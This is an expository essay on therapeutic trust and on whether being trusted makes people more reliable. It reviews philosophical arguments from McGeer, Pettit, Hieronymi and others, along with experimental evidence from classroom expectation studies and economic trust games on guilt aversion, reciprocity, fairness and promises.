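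The same doubt applies to Pelligra's explanation. A driver who wants to deserve praise should also return a wallet left on the back seat, though nobody trusted him with it. Pettit would call him virtuous, and virtue is one of the standing traits that trust-responsiveness was supposed not to require. Pelligra can answer that the trustor has knowingly exposed herself to harm, and that an impartial spectator would think worse of someone who took advantage of that. In his game, she loses 5 if the trustee lets her down. But then her trust makes the trustee more reliable only if he thinks it worse to betray her than to take the same money from someone who never trusted him. To test whether people think this way, an experimenter would have to give two groups the same choice with the same payoffs, and change only whether someone had trusted them.

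## Trust that develops a person's capacity to be trusted

A person can honour trust out of a desire for esteem without becoming more trustworthy in the long run. In *The ethics of trust* (1960), the philosopher H. J. N. Horsburgh used the term "therapeutic trust" for trust that someone extends partly to make the trustee more trustworthy. Holton later gave the example of a shopkeeper who discovers that a new employee has a conviction for petty theft. She may still put him in charge of the till, without believing that he is honest, because she thinks this is the best way to draw him back into the moral community.

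Most examples since then have concerned adolescents. *Full-Blooded Trust as a Respectful Attitude* (Morin-Martel, 2026) describes a father, Omar, who leaves his daughter Sarah alone for the weekend and tells her that he trusts her not to throw a party. Given her record, he can't believe that she will behave, and he isn't even optimistic that she will. But he is confident that she can eventually become trustworthy, and he thinks that she won't do so unless people trust her.

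*Therapeutic trust* (Carter, 2022) describes someone going away for the weekend who could ask a reliable friend to mind the house and feed the pets, or a 16-year-old nephew with no record of responsibility. Suppose the friend is 95% reliable and the nephew 60%, and that a failure would cost £200. Choosing the nephew then costs an extra 0.35 × £200 = £70 on average. If the experience makes him ten percentage points more reliable whenever someone later depends on him with £200 at stake, each of those occasions saves an average of £20, and four of them more than recover the £70. Much of the saving may go to his teachers and employers, though the aunt or uncle who trusted him took the risk.

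If the weekend doesn't change him, the £70 is lost. Carter similarly argues that a therapeutic purpose doesn't make trust good, because people can be better or worse at this kind of trusting, as at any other. So it matters how trust is supposed to improve someone, and whether it does.

### Trust as hope

McGeer (2008), in *Trust, hope and empowerment*, argues that the capacity to hope is a large part of what makes trust rational. The parents in her example have poor evidence about their teenagers, so they can't reasonably believe that all will be well. But they can hope for it as long as they think it possible. Hoping also gives them something to do, because the outcome depends on how the teenagers act, and the parents can influence that.

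McGeer (2004) had already argued in *The Art of Good Hope* that other people's hopes help us learn to act for ourselves. She called this help "scaffolding", developmental psychologists' term for support that lets a child do what it can't yet do alone. For example, parents help a baby learn to talk by answering its babble as if it meant something. She also described ways of hoping badly. Wishful people leave the result to luck or to others, while willful people pursue it with little regard for anyone else. Parents who hope responsively would pay attention to what their daughter can manage and leave her room to manage it.

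Pettit's trustee wants the trustor to think well of him, and he could satisfy that desire by keeping up appearances. McGeer's trustee takes the trustor's hopeful picture of him as showing what he could be, and wants to live up to it. Appearances won't satisfy that desire, so it could still move him when nobody is watching, and it might outlast his dealings with this trustor. However, he has to like the picture, and a 16-year-old may have no wish to be the person her parents hope she will become.

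### The empowering theory

McGeer and Pettit set out a fuller theory in their 2017 paper *The Empowering Theory of Trust*, which begins by distinguishing two ways in which someone can be trustworthy. He may already be disposed to prove reliable before this trustor comes along, or he may form that disposition in response to her. They compare this with immunity to a disease, which a person may already have or may develop on exposure.

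The trustor may not care which kind of trustee she has, since both do what she trusts them to do. The difference matters more to the next person who relies on the trustee. A disposition that the daughter forms in response to her parents may not extend to a neighbour who asks her to feed the cat, just as antibodies against measles don't protect against mumps. Therapeutic trust therefore has to do more than produce a disposition of the second kind, because the parents want other people to be able to trust her too.

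Dispositions to respond to trust also vary in strength, which McGeer and Pettit measure in two ways. Dependability is how many situations trigger the disposition. The daughter is more dependable if she responds to being trusted with her brother or a friend's secret as well as the house. Durability is how well the disposition survives disruption. Hers is more durable if it would survive a quarrel with her parents, or friends turning up at the door with beer. The ring of Gyges is an extreme test. Someone who would start stealing if he became invisible has a disposition that depends on other people being able to see him, however dependable he is in ordinary life.

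A person can have either dependability or durability without the other. A bookkeeper may honour every trust her clients place in her for twenty years and then steal from them when she falls into debt. Her brother may let down everyone except his oldest friend, whom he would not betray for any sum. Dependability is much easier to observe, because people see it every time they rely on someone in a new way. Durability shows only when something goes wrong, so parents who have had a year of quiet weekends may know little about it.

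McGeer and Pettit then give two arguments that open reliance strengthens the disposition. The first is that it encourages the person relied on. When the parents openly rely on their daughter, they show her that they think she can do what they need, and people who think they can do something are more likely to try it and to keep going when it gets difficult. The second is that openly relying on someone amounts to an implicit request. A request gives the other person a reason to help but leaves her free to refuse, so it treats her as someone who can decide for herself. If she doesn't refuse, she has come close to accepting.

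Encouragement works only if the trustee believes it. Sarah knows her own record, so she may suspect that her father doesn't really have faith in her. A request avoids this problem, because he can sincerely ask her not to throw a party even if he expects her to throw one. But a request only gives her one more reason to behave. It doesn't necessarily make her better at acting on reasons, just as asking someone to carry a heavy box doesn't make them stronger. An unspoken request also doesn't always create an obligation, since she may never have wanted the job.

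### Calling someone trustworthy

McGeer and Pettit also argue that treating someone as trustworthy can help make them trustworthy. Their example comes from George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*. A young doctor, Lydgate, accepts a loan of £1,000 from a banker, Bulstrode. Soon afterwards, a man who has been blackmailing Bulstrode dies under Lydgate's care. The town concludes that the loan was a bribe, and Lydgate himself can't be sure it didn't influence him. Dorothea tells him that she believes in him before he has explained anything. He then tells her the whole story, which he had been too proud to tell anyone else. Eliot remarks that the presence of a noble nature "changes the lights for us" and helps us believe that others can judge our character as a whole.

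Dorothea's confidence lets Lydgate see himself again as an honest man in a bad position. This change is real, and a request or a wish to impress her doesn't explain it well. It is less clear that her confidence makes him stronger in the long run. By the end of the novel he has given up his medical research for a practice among wealthy patients, and he regards himself as a failure. Dorothea was also largely right about him, whereas Omar would be crediting Sarah with a quality he thinks she lacks.

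*From Trust to Trustworthiness* gives a more general reason why the word itself can have an effect. Some generalisations about men and women hold because they try to live up to the terms "masculine" and "feminine". The concept of trustworthiness may work the same way. Once people have a word for someone who responds well when others count on her, they can aim to be like that and hold each other to it. This describes how a whole society might keep up a standard, so it doesn't follow that telling one teenager she is trustworthy will make her so.

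### Capacity or effort?

All of this could happen even if the daughter only tries harder while her parents are counting on her, and her capacity to be trusted doesn't grow. But extra effort can turn into capacity. A weightlifter who trains harder every week because her friends cheer her on will be stronger by the end of the year, even when they aren't there. If trust works like this, being trusted over many weekends might do a good deal for the daughter's character, though a single weekend would do little.

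McGeer and Pettit call their case broadly empirical, but they don't test it. The best-known evidence on how high expectations affect people comes from schools. In *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson reported an experiment at an elementary school in California. They gave the pupils an intelligence test and told the teachers that it had identified children who were about to make unusual progress. In fact they had chosen these children, about a fifth of the school, at random. By the end of the school year the chosen children had gained about 12 IQ points on average and the others about 8. The difference was about 15 points in the first grade and 10 in the second, with no clear effect in the higher grades.

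The following year, the children moved on to teachers who had not received such predictions. Like the suspicious aunt's arrival, the change of teacher shows whether a gain outlasts the expectation that produced it. The youngest children, whose gains had looked most impressive, lost their advantage, while the older children's advantage grew.

The first year's figures are also doubtful. The educational psychologist Robert Thorndike pointed out that one first-grade class averaged about 31 on the reasoning part of the test at the start of the experiment. An average that low would suggest severe intellectual disability, but these were ordinary schoolchildren, so the test was probably not measuring their reasoning at all.

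Later work suggests that the effect is real but modest. In 1984 Stephen Raudenbush compared 18 experiments of this kind and found that false predictions made a difference mainly when teachers received them within about two weeks of meeting the children, presumably because teachers who had already formed their own opinions did not believe them. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed the field in 2005 and concluded that teachers' expectations do fulfil themselves, but that the effects are usually small and more likely to fade than to build up. They thought the effects might be much larger for children from stigmatised groups. They also thought that teachers' expectations may predict how pupils will do mostly because teachers judge pupils accurately.

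These studies are only indirect evidence about trust because they measure how much children learn, and a child can improve at reasoning without becoming more honest. Rosenthal's explanation was that teachers with high expectations are warmer, teach more material, give pupils more chances to answer and give them more feedback. If so, the children's abilities may have grown because of the extra teaching. Something similar could happen at home, since parents who really expect their daughter to cope are more likely to show her how to turn off the water. The teachers also believed what they were told, whereas a parent who trusts therapeutically has doubts.

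A small experiment by Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen, published in 1975, comes closer to what McGeer and Pettit have in mind. Adults repeatedly told one class of fifth-graders that they were neat and tidy, and told a second class that they ought to be. A third class heard neither message. When the experimenters handed out wrapped sweets, the children in the first class put more of their wrappers in the bin than the others did. They were still doing so about two weeks later, when the second class had mostly returned to its earlier behaviour. This suggests that telling children they are tidy works better than telling them they should be, and that the effect can last after the adults stop saying it. But two weeks is a short time, and with so few classes the difference may partly reflect the particular children or their teachers.

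Newer experiments with 328 kindergarten children tested honesty directly. OISE, the University of Toronto's education institute, reports that the researchers varied whether an adult asked the child for help and whether she expressed trust in the child. They then gave the child a counting test with an opportunity to cheat. The Sector's *Trust is a must* reports that children cheated less if the adult had trusted them with a small task, such as holding her house keys, and had told them she would trust them in future.

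Holding the keys had nothing to do with the counting test, so the children who didn't cheat were doing more than carrying out the adult's request. They may have begun to think of themselves as people others could trust, or they may have liked her and not wanted to disappoint her. Because the test came soon after she trusted them, we can't tell from the result whether they had become more honest or were making an effort that day.

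### Is it only pretended trust?

Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, argues that people who trust despite their doubts are not trusting fully. She considers a drama class exercise in which someone stands in a circle of people, closes her eyes and lets herself fall backwards. She may fall because she believes the others will catch her. Or she may doubt that they will and fall anyway, because it would be good for the group. Hieronymi calls the first case "full-fledged" trust. In the second, the person only entrusts herself to the others. On her view, the more someone needs reasons such as the benefits of trusting to overcome their doubts, the less they trust.

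She supports this with the example of a woman who agrees to meet a man for dinner, then hears that his friends are celebrating that evening at his favourite restaurant. The woman doubts that he will come, but she goes anyway, and he turns up. When she tells him that she doubted him, he may be more hurt by the doubt than impressed that she went. The daughter could make the same complaint if she learned why her parents had left her in charge.

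Hieronymi also thinks that people who had doubts about a trustee are betrayed less if he lets them down. For example, you might tell someone a secret while fully believing in him, or despite having doubts. If he would give it away for the same reasons in both cases, she finds it plausible that the betrayal is worse when you fully believed in him, because there was more trust to betray.

Carter disagrees about both the secret and the complaint. If someone's complete faith in a friend were irrational, she might feel more betrayed when he told her secret, but he wouldn't have done anything worse to her. A teenager who learned of her parents' doubts might just as naturally thank them as complain. She could say that they must really have trusted her, since they left her in charge without believing that she would manage. Carter claims only that the complaint isn't enough by itself to show that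 therapeutic trust is second-rate, not that thanks would be more appropriate.

He also argues that trust can still be genuine when people take precautions. Parents who lend a teenager the car and buy extra insurance are allowing for a crash, but the insurance only limits their losses, and the teenager could still let them down. Sending someone along to supervise the driving would be different, because the supervisor would take over part of what the parents were supposed to be trusting the teenager to do.

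These replies make it reasonable to keep calling the attitude trust, but they don't remove the difference in belief. The encouragement argument depends on that difference, because the daughter may respond to how confident she thinks her parents are. Hieronymi herself accepts that entrusting something to someone whose trustworthiness is in doubt can be fully justified. If McGeer is right that such trust consists largely of hope, the parents are not pretending as long as they profess only hope. Omar is more vulnerable to the objection, because he tells Sarah that he trusts her.

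### Is it manipulative or patronising?

Morin-Martel presses this point with the philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between recognition respect and appraisal respect. People owe recognition respect to anyone who can act for reasons, whatever their character. Appraisal respect is a good opinion of someone's character or conduct, and has to be earned. A trustor who believes the trustee is trustworthy shows appraisal respect, but Omar doesn't believe this about Sarah. She may need to think he does for his trust to have the effect he wants. Morin-Martel therefore finds something manipulative in Omar's trust, and describes it as a mild and paternalistic form of concealment.

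Morin-Martel still thinks it is probably not wrong in Omar's case. Omar is Sarah's father, and people generally expect parents to trust teenagers a little further than the evidence supports when not much is at stake. He also wants to treat her as a father should, so trusting her is more than a technique. This defence depends on their relationship, so it is weaker for a manager who does the same with an adult employee.

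Carter describes a much worse case, in which a chief executive gives a junior employee an enormous responsibility, hoping that a trusting relationship will lead to romance. The executive may know that nobody could reasonably expect the employee to succeed. Carter counts this as therapeutic trust because it aims to build trust between them. It is wrong because the executive is using the employee's willingness to respond to trust for a purpose the employee has not accepted, and is setting a task the employee will probably fail. Omar, by contrast, sets Sarah a task she could manage, and she stands to gain the most if she does.

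The parents can also avoid the charge by being open about their doubts. They could tell their daughter that they aren't sure she will keep the house in order, but that they think she can and would like to give her the chance. This hides nothing from her and treats her as someone who can decide what to do, though it is a smaller compliment than full confidence. In Hertzberg's example from *Los olvidados*, Pedro knew that the principal had every reason to doubt him, but he still took the errand seriously. The school experiments can't show whether this kind of trust works as well as real confidence, because the teachers in them believed the predictions and had no doubts to admit.

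## Experiments on whether being trusted makes people more reliable

If Pettit and McGeer are right, people should be reliable more often when they think someone is counting on them. This effect depends on perceived confidence, the trustee's estimate of how strongly the trustor expects him to be reliable. Economists have tested this with trust games and disagree about the results. Trustees who think their partner is confident in them generally do honour trust more often, but it is much less clear that the partner's confidence is the reason.

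### The Oxford experiment

Bacharach and colleagues ran the experiment on trustors' estimates described earlier, but they designed it mainly to test the trustees. It took place in Oxford in 2001 with 80 people, most of them students, in ten sessions of four trustors and four trustees. Each trustee played once with each trustor in the session, which makes 160 plays by 40 trustees. The game came in three versions, with payoffs in pounds (the trustor's first):

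| | Gratuitous | Kind | Needy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustor trusts, trustee honours | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Trustor trusts, trustee violates | −3, 4.50 | −3, 4.50 | −3, 4.50 |
| Trustor withholds | 0, 3 | 0, 0 | −1.50, 0 |

Once the trustor has trusted him, the trustee faces the same choice in every version. Honouring her trust costs him £1.50 and leaves her £6 better off. The versions differ only in what happens if she withholds trust. The gratuitous version is Pelligra's game with smaller sums, and her trust doesn't benefit the trustee. In the kind and needy versions, he gains from being trusted. In the needy version, she also loses money if she withholds trust, so she has more need to trust him. A simple dislike of unequal payoffs can't explain any difference in his behaviour between versions, since he always chooses between the same payoffs.

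In each round, every trustor stated how likely she thought her partner was to honour her trust. Every trustee then saw the average of the other three trustors' statements and guessed what his own partner had stated. Both partners then made their choices in the game at the same time. The experimenters paid participants for accurate statements and guesses as well as for the game.

They showed the trustee other people's confidence instead of his partner's because a trustor who knew that her partner would see her statement might exaggerate it to influence him. They made the choices simultaneous because a trustee who had already seen his partner trust him would conclude that she was fairly confident, so there would be few low guesses to study.

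Trustees honoured trust in 27%, 40% and 52% of plays in the three versions. Those who guessed that their partner's confidence was higher honoured trust more often. With the three versions combined, trustees honoured trust 21% of the time when their guess was below about 30%, 44% when it was between about 30% and 70%, and 81% when it was higher.

The authors summarised the data with this equation:

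f = Φ(−0.80 + 1.32 g_K + 2.17 g_N + 0.91 s)

Here f is the chance that the trustee honours trust, and Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard normal distribution is below x. The variable g_K is the trustee's guess, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the kind version and 0 otherwise, and g_N is the same for the needy version. The variable s is 1 for a few participants whose choices the authors thought might have had unrelated causes (two turned out to be a couple), and 0 for everyone else.

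For example, an ordinary trustee in the kind version who guesses that his partner is 50% confident has a chance of Φ(−0.80 + 0.66) = Φ(−0.14), or about 44%. In the needy version the same guess gives about 61%. Over the whole range of guesses, the equation gives these chances:

| | Gratuitous | Kind | Needy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess of 0% | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| Guess of 100% | 21% | 70% | 92% |

The chance that a trustee honours trust rises by 0.49 in the kind version and 0.70 in the needy version, and doesn't measurably change in the gratuitous one. About a fifth of trustees would honour trust even if they thought their partner had no confidence in them. The paper left open whether the three curves would start from the same point, but gave a reason why they might. A trustee who is sure that his partner expects betrayal will also expect her to withhold trust, so his choice can't reward her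 for being kind or help her if she is in need.

The estimates are imprecise. With the rest of the equation held fixed, the 95% confidence interval for the kind version's slope is consistent with a rise of about 0.12 to 0.72.

The flat line in the gratuitous version counts against Pelligra's prediction that trust-responsive people would honour trust even in this game. It fits Bacharach and colleagues' suggestion that people care about a trustor's confidence only if they feel some sympathy or respect for her. Someone who gains nothing from her trust may instead feel that she is taking him for granted.

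### Does the guess cause the choice?

People tend to think that others are like themselves, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Suppose a trustee has already decided to honour his partner's trust because he is honest. When the experimenter asks what his partner expects, he may reason that most people would do the same and that she probably knows this, so he guesses high. A trustee who means to keep the money may assume that everyone would, and guess low. High guesses would then be correlated with honest choices even if no trustee cared what his partner expected.

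Bacharach and colleagues call this problem double projection. They argue that if trustees were only projecting, those who made the same guess would be equally likely to honour trust whichever version of the game they played. Since the three fitted curves differ, they conclude that projection can't be the explanation.

This argument overlooks the fact that more people may be honest in one version than in another. Suppose that 60% of trustees who mean to honour trust guess high, that only 20% of the others do, and that the guess itself influences nobody. If 27% of trustees mean to honour trust, as in the gratuitous version, the share of high guessers who do so is

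0.27 × 0.6 / (0.27 × 0.6 + 0.73 × 0.2) = 53%.

If 52% intend to honour it, as in the needy version, the share is 76%. Projection alone separates the curves.

In this example, the people who guessed low would also differ, with 16% honouring trust in one version and 35% in the other, but the fitted curves all start at 21%. That common starting point is better evidence against projection than the separation of the curves. However, the data are too limited to establish that the starting points are the same, because their margins of error allow a gap as large as the one in the example.

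The differences in slope are uncertain too. The authors' first equation also included the trustees' age, sex and course of study. In that equation all three slopes were positive and statistically significant, at 0.018, 0.022 and 0.027 per percentage point of guess, with standard errors of 0.008 or 0.009. The slope in the gratuitous version disappeared only as the authors removed insignificant variables and re-estimated the equation. The evidence against Pelligra's prediction may therefore be weaker than it seemed, but if so, the argument against projection is weaker too.

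Most trustees also behaved in much the same way throughout. The variance in honouring trust was nearly eight times as large between people as within one person's choices. So much of the slope may come from comparing honest people who guessed high with less honest people who guessed low, which is the pattern projection would produce.

The experiment could have provided a better test. The average each trustee saw depended on which other trustors happened to be in the session, not on his own intentions. If trustees who saw high averages honoured trust more often, projection could not explain it. The averages did affect what trustees guessed (the correlation was 0.47), but as *Testing Guilt Aversion* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2007) points out, the experimenters didn't report whether the averages affected what trustees did.

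People may also attend to their partner's confidence only because an experimenter has just asked them about it. In *Trust Responsiveness and Beliefs*, Guerra and Zizzo (2004) compared three conditions. In one they asked for players' beliefs and passed on a summary, in another they asked but passed nothing on, and in the third they didn't ask. They concluded that trust-responsiveness was robust "insofar as we can tell", and the rates of trusting and honouring trust were no different whether or not they asked. This makes it unlikely that the questions create the behaviour. It doesn't rule out projection, because a trustee who hears nothing about other people's confidence has little except his own intentions from which to guess it.

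### Telling trustees what their partners expect

The obvious solution is to tell trustees what their partner expects instead of asking them to guess. Ellingsen and colleagues did this in three experiments with 455 students in Sweden and Norway. To encourage honest answers, the experimenters asked trustors what they expected without telling them that their partners would see the answers. The trustees knew that the trustors had not been told.

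In one experiment, a trustor could send 50 Norwegian kroner to a trustee, who received 250 and could return any multiple of 50. Of the 98 trustors, 88 sent the money. The correlation between what they expected back and what they got was 0.09, not statistically different from zero. In the Swedish experiment, where one student divided money with another without any act of trust, the correlation was −0.08.

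The remaining experiment is the most informative of the three because it closely copied one by Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006). In this game, a trustee who honours trust rolls a die, and the trustor gets nothing if the roll is unlucky, so she can't be sure whether he betrayed her. Charness and Dufwenberg asked trustees to guess how likely their partner thought it was that they would honour trust. The average guess was 54% among those who did and 40% among those who didn't. When Ellingsen and colleagues instead told trustees their partner's actual estimate, the averages were 42% and 46%. Those who honoured trust no longer had the higher average, as one would expect if projection had produced the original difference. With only 44 trustees, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

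Sapienza, Zingales and Ernesto Reuben also told trustees what their partners expected, and did find an effect. Their participants were business students at Northwestern University. A trustor could keep $50 or send it, in which case the trustee received $150 and could return as much as he liked. Each trustee decided first without knowing what his partner expected, and then again with a new partner whose expectation he knew. For the second decision, the experimenters chose partners with extreme expectations, who thought they would get back either less than $10 or more than $70.

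| Partner's expectation | Trustees | Average return, not knowing | Average return, knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $10 | 24 | $53.75 | $40.63 |
| More than $70 | 28 | $52.14 | $58.29 |

The fall of about $13 was statistically significant, but the rise of about $6 was not. Just over half of the trustees who faced a pessimist gave back less than before, while most of those who faced an optimist gave back the same amount. Returns had less room to rise because many trustees were already giving back $75, or half the money, and hardly anyone returned more than that.

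Projection can't explain this result, because each trustee is compared with himself and the experimenters supplied the expectation. Most trustees weren't simply copying a number from the screen either, since only 30% of those who changed their decision returned exactly what their partner expected. But people who make the same decision twice, with one new piece of information the second time, may suspect that the experimenter wants them to use it. A low expectation may also give a trustee who wants to keep more of the money an excuse, because he can tell himself that his partner won't mind.

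Reuben and colleagues think Ellingsen and colleagues' procedure may have hidden a real effect. The experimenters told trustees that the trustors didn't know anyone would see their expectations, which may have made trustees wonder whether the trustors had guessed that someone would and exaggerated. This is possible, but trustors could earn money by being accurate. A simpler explanation is that extreme expectations have more influence than moderate ones. In the Norwegian trust game, most trustors expected to get back between 20% and 60% of the money, and a trustee might see little difference between those figures.

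### Guilt aversion

Economists usually explain these effects by guilt aversion, a dislike of letting other people down. In the standard model, a trustee values an outcome at his own earnings minus an amount proportional to the trustor's disappointment, which is how much less she gets than she expected.

A game used by Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure of belief–dependent preferences in a trust game*, shows how this works. If the trustor continues a partnership, the trustee can share the profit, so that each gets €2, or take all €4. Let q be his estimate of her confidence that he will share. She then expects 2q euros, and if he takes everything she is disappointed by that amount. Let θ be how much each euro of her disappointment bothers him. Taking is worth 4 − 2θq to him and sharing is worth 2, so he shares if

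4 − 2θq ≤ 2, that is, θq ≥ 1.

A man with θ = 2 will share if he thinks she is at least 50% confident. With θ = 1.25, he must think she is at least 80% confident, and with θ below 1 he will take the money however much she trusts him. Each person switches at a particular value of q, but in a group with many different values of θ, the proportion who share rises gradually with q, as it does in the Oxford data.

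Guilt aversion differs from the motive in Pettit's argument, which is the trustee's desire for the trustor's good opinion. A guilt-averse trustee minds disappointing the trustor even if she never finds out who he is. Ellingsen and colleagues kept everyone's identity secret, so their trustees had little esteem to win or lose. Their results therefore count against guilt aversion more than against Pettit's argument. The researchers say that pride and shame could still explain why people were generous.

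### Reciprocity

Reciprocity, the wish to repay kindness with kindness, can make trustees respond to confidence in the opposite way. If the trustor in the partnership game is sure her partner will share, she continues because she expects to double her own €1. If she continues even though she thinks he will probably take everything, she is risking her money mostly for his benefit. Her trust is kinder when she expects less from it, so a partner who repays kindness should be more willing to share when he thinks her confidence is low.

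An experiment mentioned earlier, in which people returned more to a trustor who knowingly took a risk on them, seems to fit this. In that experiment, reported in *The value of vulnerability* (Bruni and Tufano, 2017), trustor and trustee each had five tokens, and each token sent was worth three to the recipient. After a first game, 56 of the 104 trustees had sent back fewer tokens than they received. In later games with new partners, the experimenters told half the trustors whether their partner had behaved fairly in that first game, and the trustees knew this. When a trustor sent all five tokens, trustees with a bad record returned about 3.3 tokens if she knew about their record and 2.3 if she didn't.

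A trustor who knows about a trustee's bad record has less reason to be confident, so if guilt aversion were the only motive, we would expect these trustees to return less. The trustees may have been repaying an unusually kind act. They may have responded as Hertzberg thinks Pedro did in *Los olvidados*, when the principal gave him the money despite everything he knew about him. Or they may have seen five tokens from someone who knew their record as a sign of real confidence. Bruni and Tufano didn't ask trustees what they thought their partner expected, so we can't tell.

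The result is not typical of research on risk. Bruni and Tufano report that in four earlier studies, the trustor's exposure to risk had no effect on what trustees did. In one, trustees had either a 50% or an 80% chance of being able to return anything, and they were no more generous to trustors who had faced the worse odds. Bruni and Tufano argue that this is because these trustors did not face the specific risk of being betrayed by someone they knew to be untrustworthy.

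If some people respond to confidence out of guilt and others out of reciprocity, their responses may cancel out, and an experiment could find no average effect even if nearly everyone responds. Attanasi and colleagues looked for both motives in the same people. They asked trustees how much they would pay back if their partner had put the chance of their sharing at 0%, 10%, and so on up to 100%. Payments should rise with the partner's expectation if the trustee is guilt-averse and fall if the trustee is a reciprocator. Both patterns appeared, but guilt aversion was more common, and trustees whose answers showed more of it were more likely to share when they played for money.

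The questions were hypothetical, and someone answering eleven in a row may feel they should vary their answers. Still, the answers show differences between trustees that an average would hide. A trustor who emphasizes her confidence will encourage some trustees and may put off a few others.

### Fairness

People who dislike unequal outcomes will often honour trust too, whatever anyone expects of them. *Guilt and Fairness* (Stringhi, 2026) sets this motive against guilt by comparing two versions of a trust game. In the ordinary version, both players get €4 if the trustor stops. If she continues, the trustee can share, giving each of them €8, or take €11 and leave her with nothing. The other version doubles the trustor's payoffs, so she gets €8 if she stops and €16 if he shares, while his payoffs stay the same.

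When the truster's stakes are doubled, she loses more if she is betrayed, so a guilt-averse trustee should be more likely to share. But sharing now leaves him with half as much as she gets, so a trustee who dislikes being worse off than others should be less likely to share. The proportion of trustees who shared fell from 44% to 20%.

Trustees also thought that their partners were less confident in this version, guessing 20% on average compared with 35%. This doesn't explain the fall, because the disappointment at stake didn't shrink. Going by these averages, the trustor expected to receive 0.35 × €8 = €2.80 from a trustee in the ordinary version and 0.20 × €16 = €3.20 in this one. Guilt should therefore still have pushed trustees slightly towards sharing, but any effect it had was too weak to prevent the fall. Guilt may still have an effect when the payoffs are equal, as they are in the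 Oxford game.

### Promises

People often have more confidence in someone who has made them a promise. If the daughter promises to look after the house, her parents will expect more of her. She may then keep her word to avoid disappointing them, or because she thinks people should keep their promises. Researchers have tried to separate these motives with promises that nobody receives, which can't raise anyone's expectations.

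Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Conscious or Fear of Hurting Another's Feeling?*, describe an experiment by Ismayilov and Potters in which trustees wrote messages to their partners, and the experimenters intercepted half of them. These are the proportions of trustees who then cooperated:

| | Message delivered | Message intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a promise | 54% | 35% |
| Contained no promise | 42% | 14% |

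People who had made a promise were more reliable even if their partner never received it. The promise itself may have mattered, but cooperation was no lower when Ismayilov and Potters reran the experiment without allowing promises, so perhaps the people who made promises were simply more trustworthy to begin with. Delivery also seems to have made a difference, but it did so even for people who had promised nothing, so expectations raised by a promise can't explain all of it. In a later experiment with a similar design, which led to the opposite conclusion, trustees who made promises returned 7.38 on average if the promise was delivered and 4.59 if it wasn't.

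Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of who chooses to promise by having all 60 participants play without promises, then with promises their partner would never see, and then with promises their partner would see. Returns were higher with private promises than with none, and letting the partner see the promises did not raise returns significantly further. They conclude that people keep promises for the sake of keeping them. Everyone played in the same order, so practice could account for some of the difference, but it is hard to see why practice would raise returns in the second stage and not in the third.

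If they are right, the parents might do better to ask their daughter for a promise than to tell her how confident they are in her. It would also mean that some apparent responses to trust are really responses to having made a promise. Similarly, Cartwright (2019), in *A survey of belief-based guilt aversion in trust and dictator games*, finds that the wider evidence is consistent with guilt aversion, but that guilt aversion is difficult to distinguish from a model in which people follow a norm they have internalized.

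### How large is the effect?

The Oxford slopes of 0.49 and 0.70 are best read as upper estimates because they include any effect of projection. Across the three Oxford versions, the correlation between trustees' guesses and their choices was 0.41. Pooling Ellingsen and colleagues' two trust games gives a correlation of about 0.03 between what trustees learned and what they did, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.14 to 0.21. The games differ, so the comparison is rough, but an effect as large as the Oxford correlation suggests should have shown up.

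Reuben and colleagues' figures lie in between. The two groups of partners' expectations differed by at least $60, and the changes in what trustees returned differed by about $19, which is at most 32 cents for each extra dollar expected.

Together, these experiments suggest that each percentage point of perceived confidence raises reliability by between zero and about a third of a percentage point on average. If a trustor raised her partner's estimate of her confidence from 50% to 80%, he might become up to ten points more reliable. The daughter in the weekend example gains 30 points from the same change, which is more than her parents could expect from any of these experiments. Her slope of 1 is higher than the slope of even the steepest part of the steepest Oxford curve, which is about 0.87.

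A gain of ten percentage points can still decide whether trusting is worthwhile. In the basic trust game described earlier, the truster comes out ahead on average if the trustee is more than two-thirds likely to honour the trust, which is true at 70% reliability but not at 60%. There is also somewhat better evidence that low expectations do harm than that high expectations do good, since only low expectations had a significant effect in Reuben and colleagues' experiment.

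### From the laboratory to lasting relationships

These games leave out most of what people usually mean by trust. The players are strangers who will not knowingly meet again, and the sums are small. In the Oxford experiment, honouring trust cost £1.50, and participants took home about £6 on average. Trustees saw their partner's confidence as a number or had to infer it from other people's numbers, whereas the daughter sees her parents hand over the keys and drive away.

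Some of these differences suggest that the effect is larger outside the laboratory. People care more about disappointing a parent or a close colleague than a stranger behind a screen, and the desire for esteem can motivate them when the trustor knows who they are. Other differences suggest that the effect is smaller. A trustee may give up £1.50 to avoid feeling guilty but not £15,000. And in a long relationship, a single expression of confidence may add little to what the two people already know about each other.

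The games also measure behavior over only about an hour, so they can't show whether someone becomes more trustworthy after a year of being trusted, which is what the parents McGeer describes hope for.

*Trust Mindsets* (Neumann, Dweck and Zaki, 2023) lists signs of self-fulfilling trust in diary studies, at work and between rival groups. But outside the laboratory, people tend to show more trust in those who have already earned it, so a link between trust and reliability in a diary study may only reflect good judgement about whom to trust. Friends and colleagues also have a reason to honour trust because they want the relationship to continue. Economists use one-shot games to remove that reason, even though few real situations resemble them.

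## How distrust, monitoring and excessive trust can lower reliability

In the laboratory, people returned less money to a partner who expected little of them. They were reacting only to a number on a screen, and suspicion in ordinary life is usually more personal. The daughter may become less reliable if her parents ring every few hours, because she may resent the calls and stop trying. She may also stop trying if they never check on her, since nobody would notice. The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others.

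### How distrust confirms itself

Distrusting someone involves thinking badly of them, so it can hurt them in a way that a lack of trust does not. D'Cruz argues in *Trust and Distrust* that undeserved distrust tends to confirm itself, because it takes away things that help people to be trustworthy. A man who feels that nothing he does will change people's minds has no incentive to seek their good opinion, and the desire for good opinion is the motive in Pettit's argument. He also gets no chance to prove to himself that he can be trusted, and he lacks the encouragement of other people's hopes that McGeer describes.

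D'Cruz quotes the philosopher Laurence Thomas, who wrote in *Ebony* in 1990 that he had sometimes looked over his shoulder to see what was frightening a white stranger, then realised the stranger was afraid of him. Thomas thought that people rarely live morally without some affirmation from others, so constant suspicion gradually weakens a person's character. This is plausible, but many people stay honest under suspicion, and neither philosopher tries to measure how often distrust makes someone worse.

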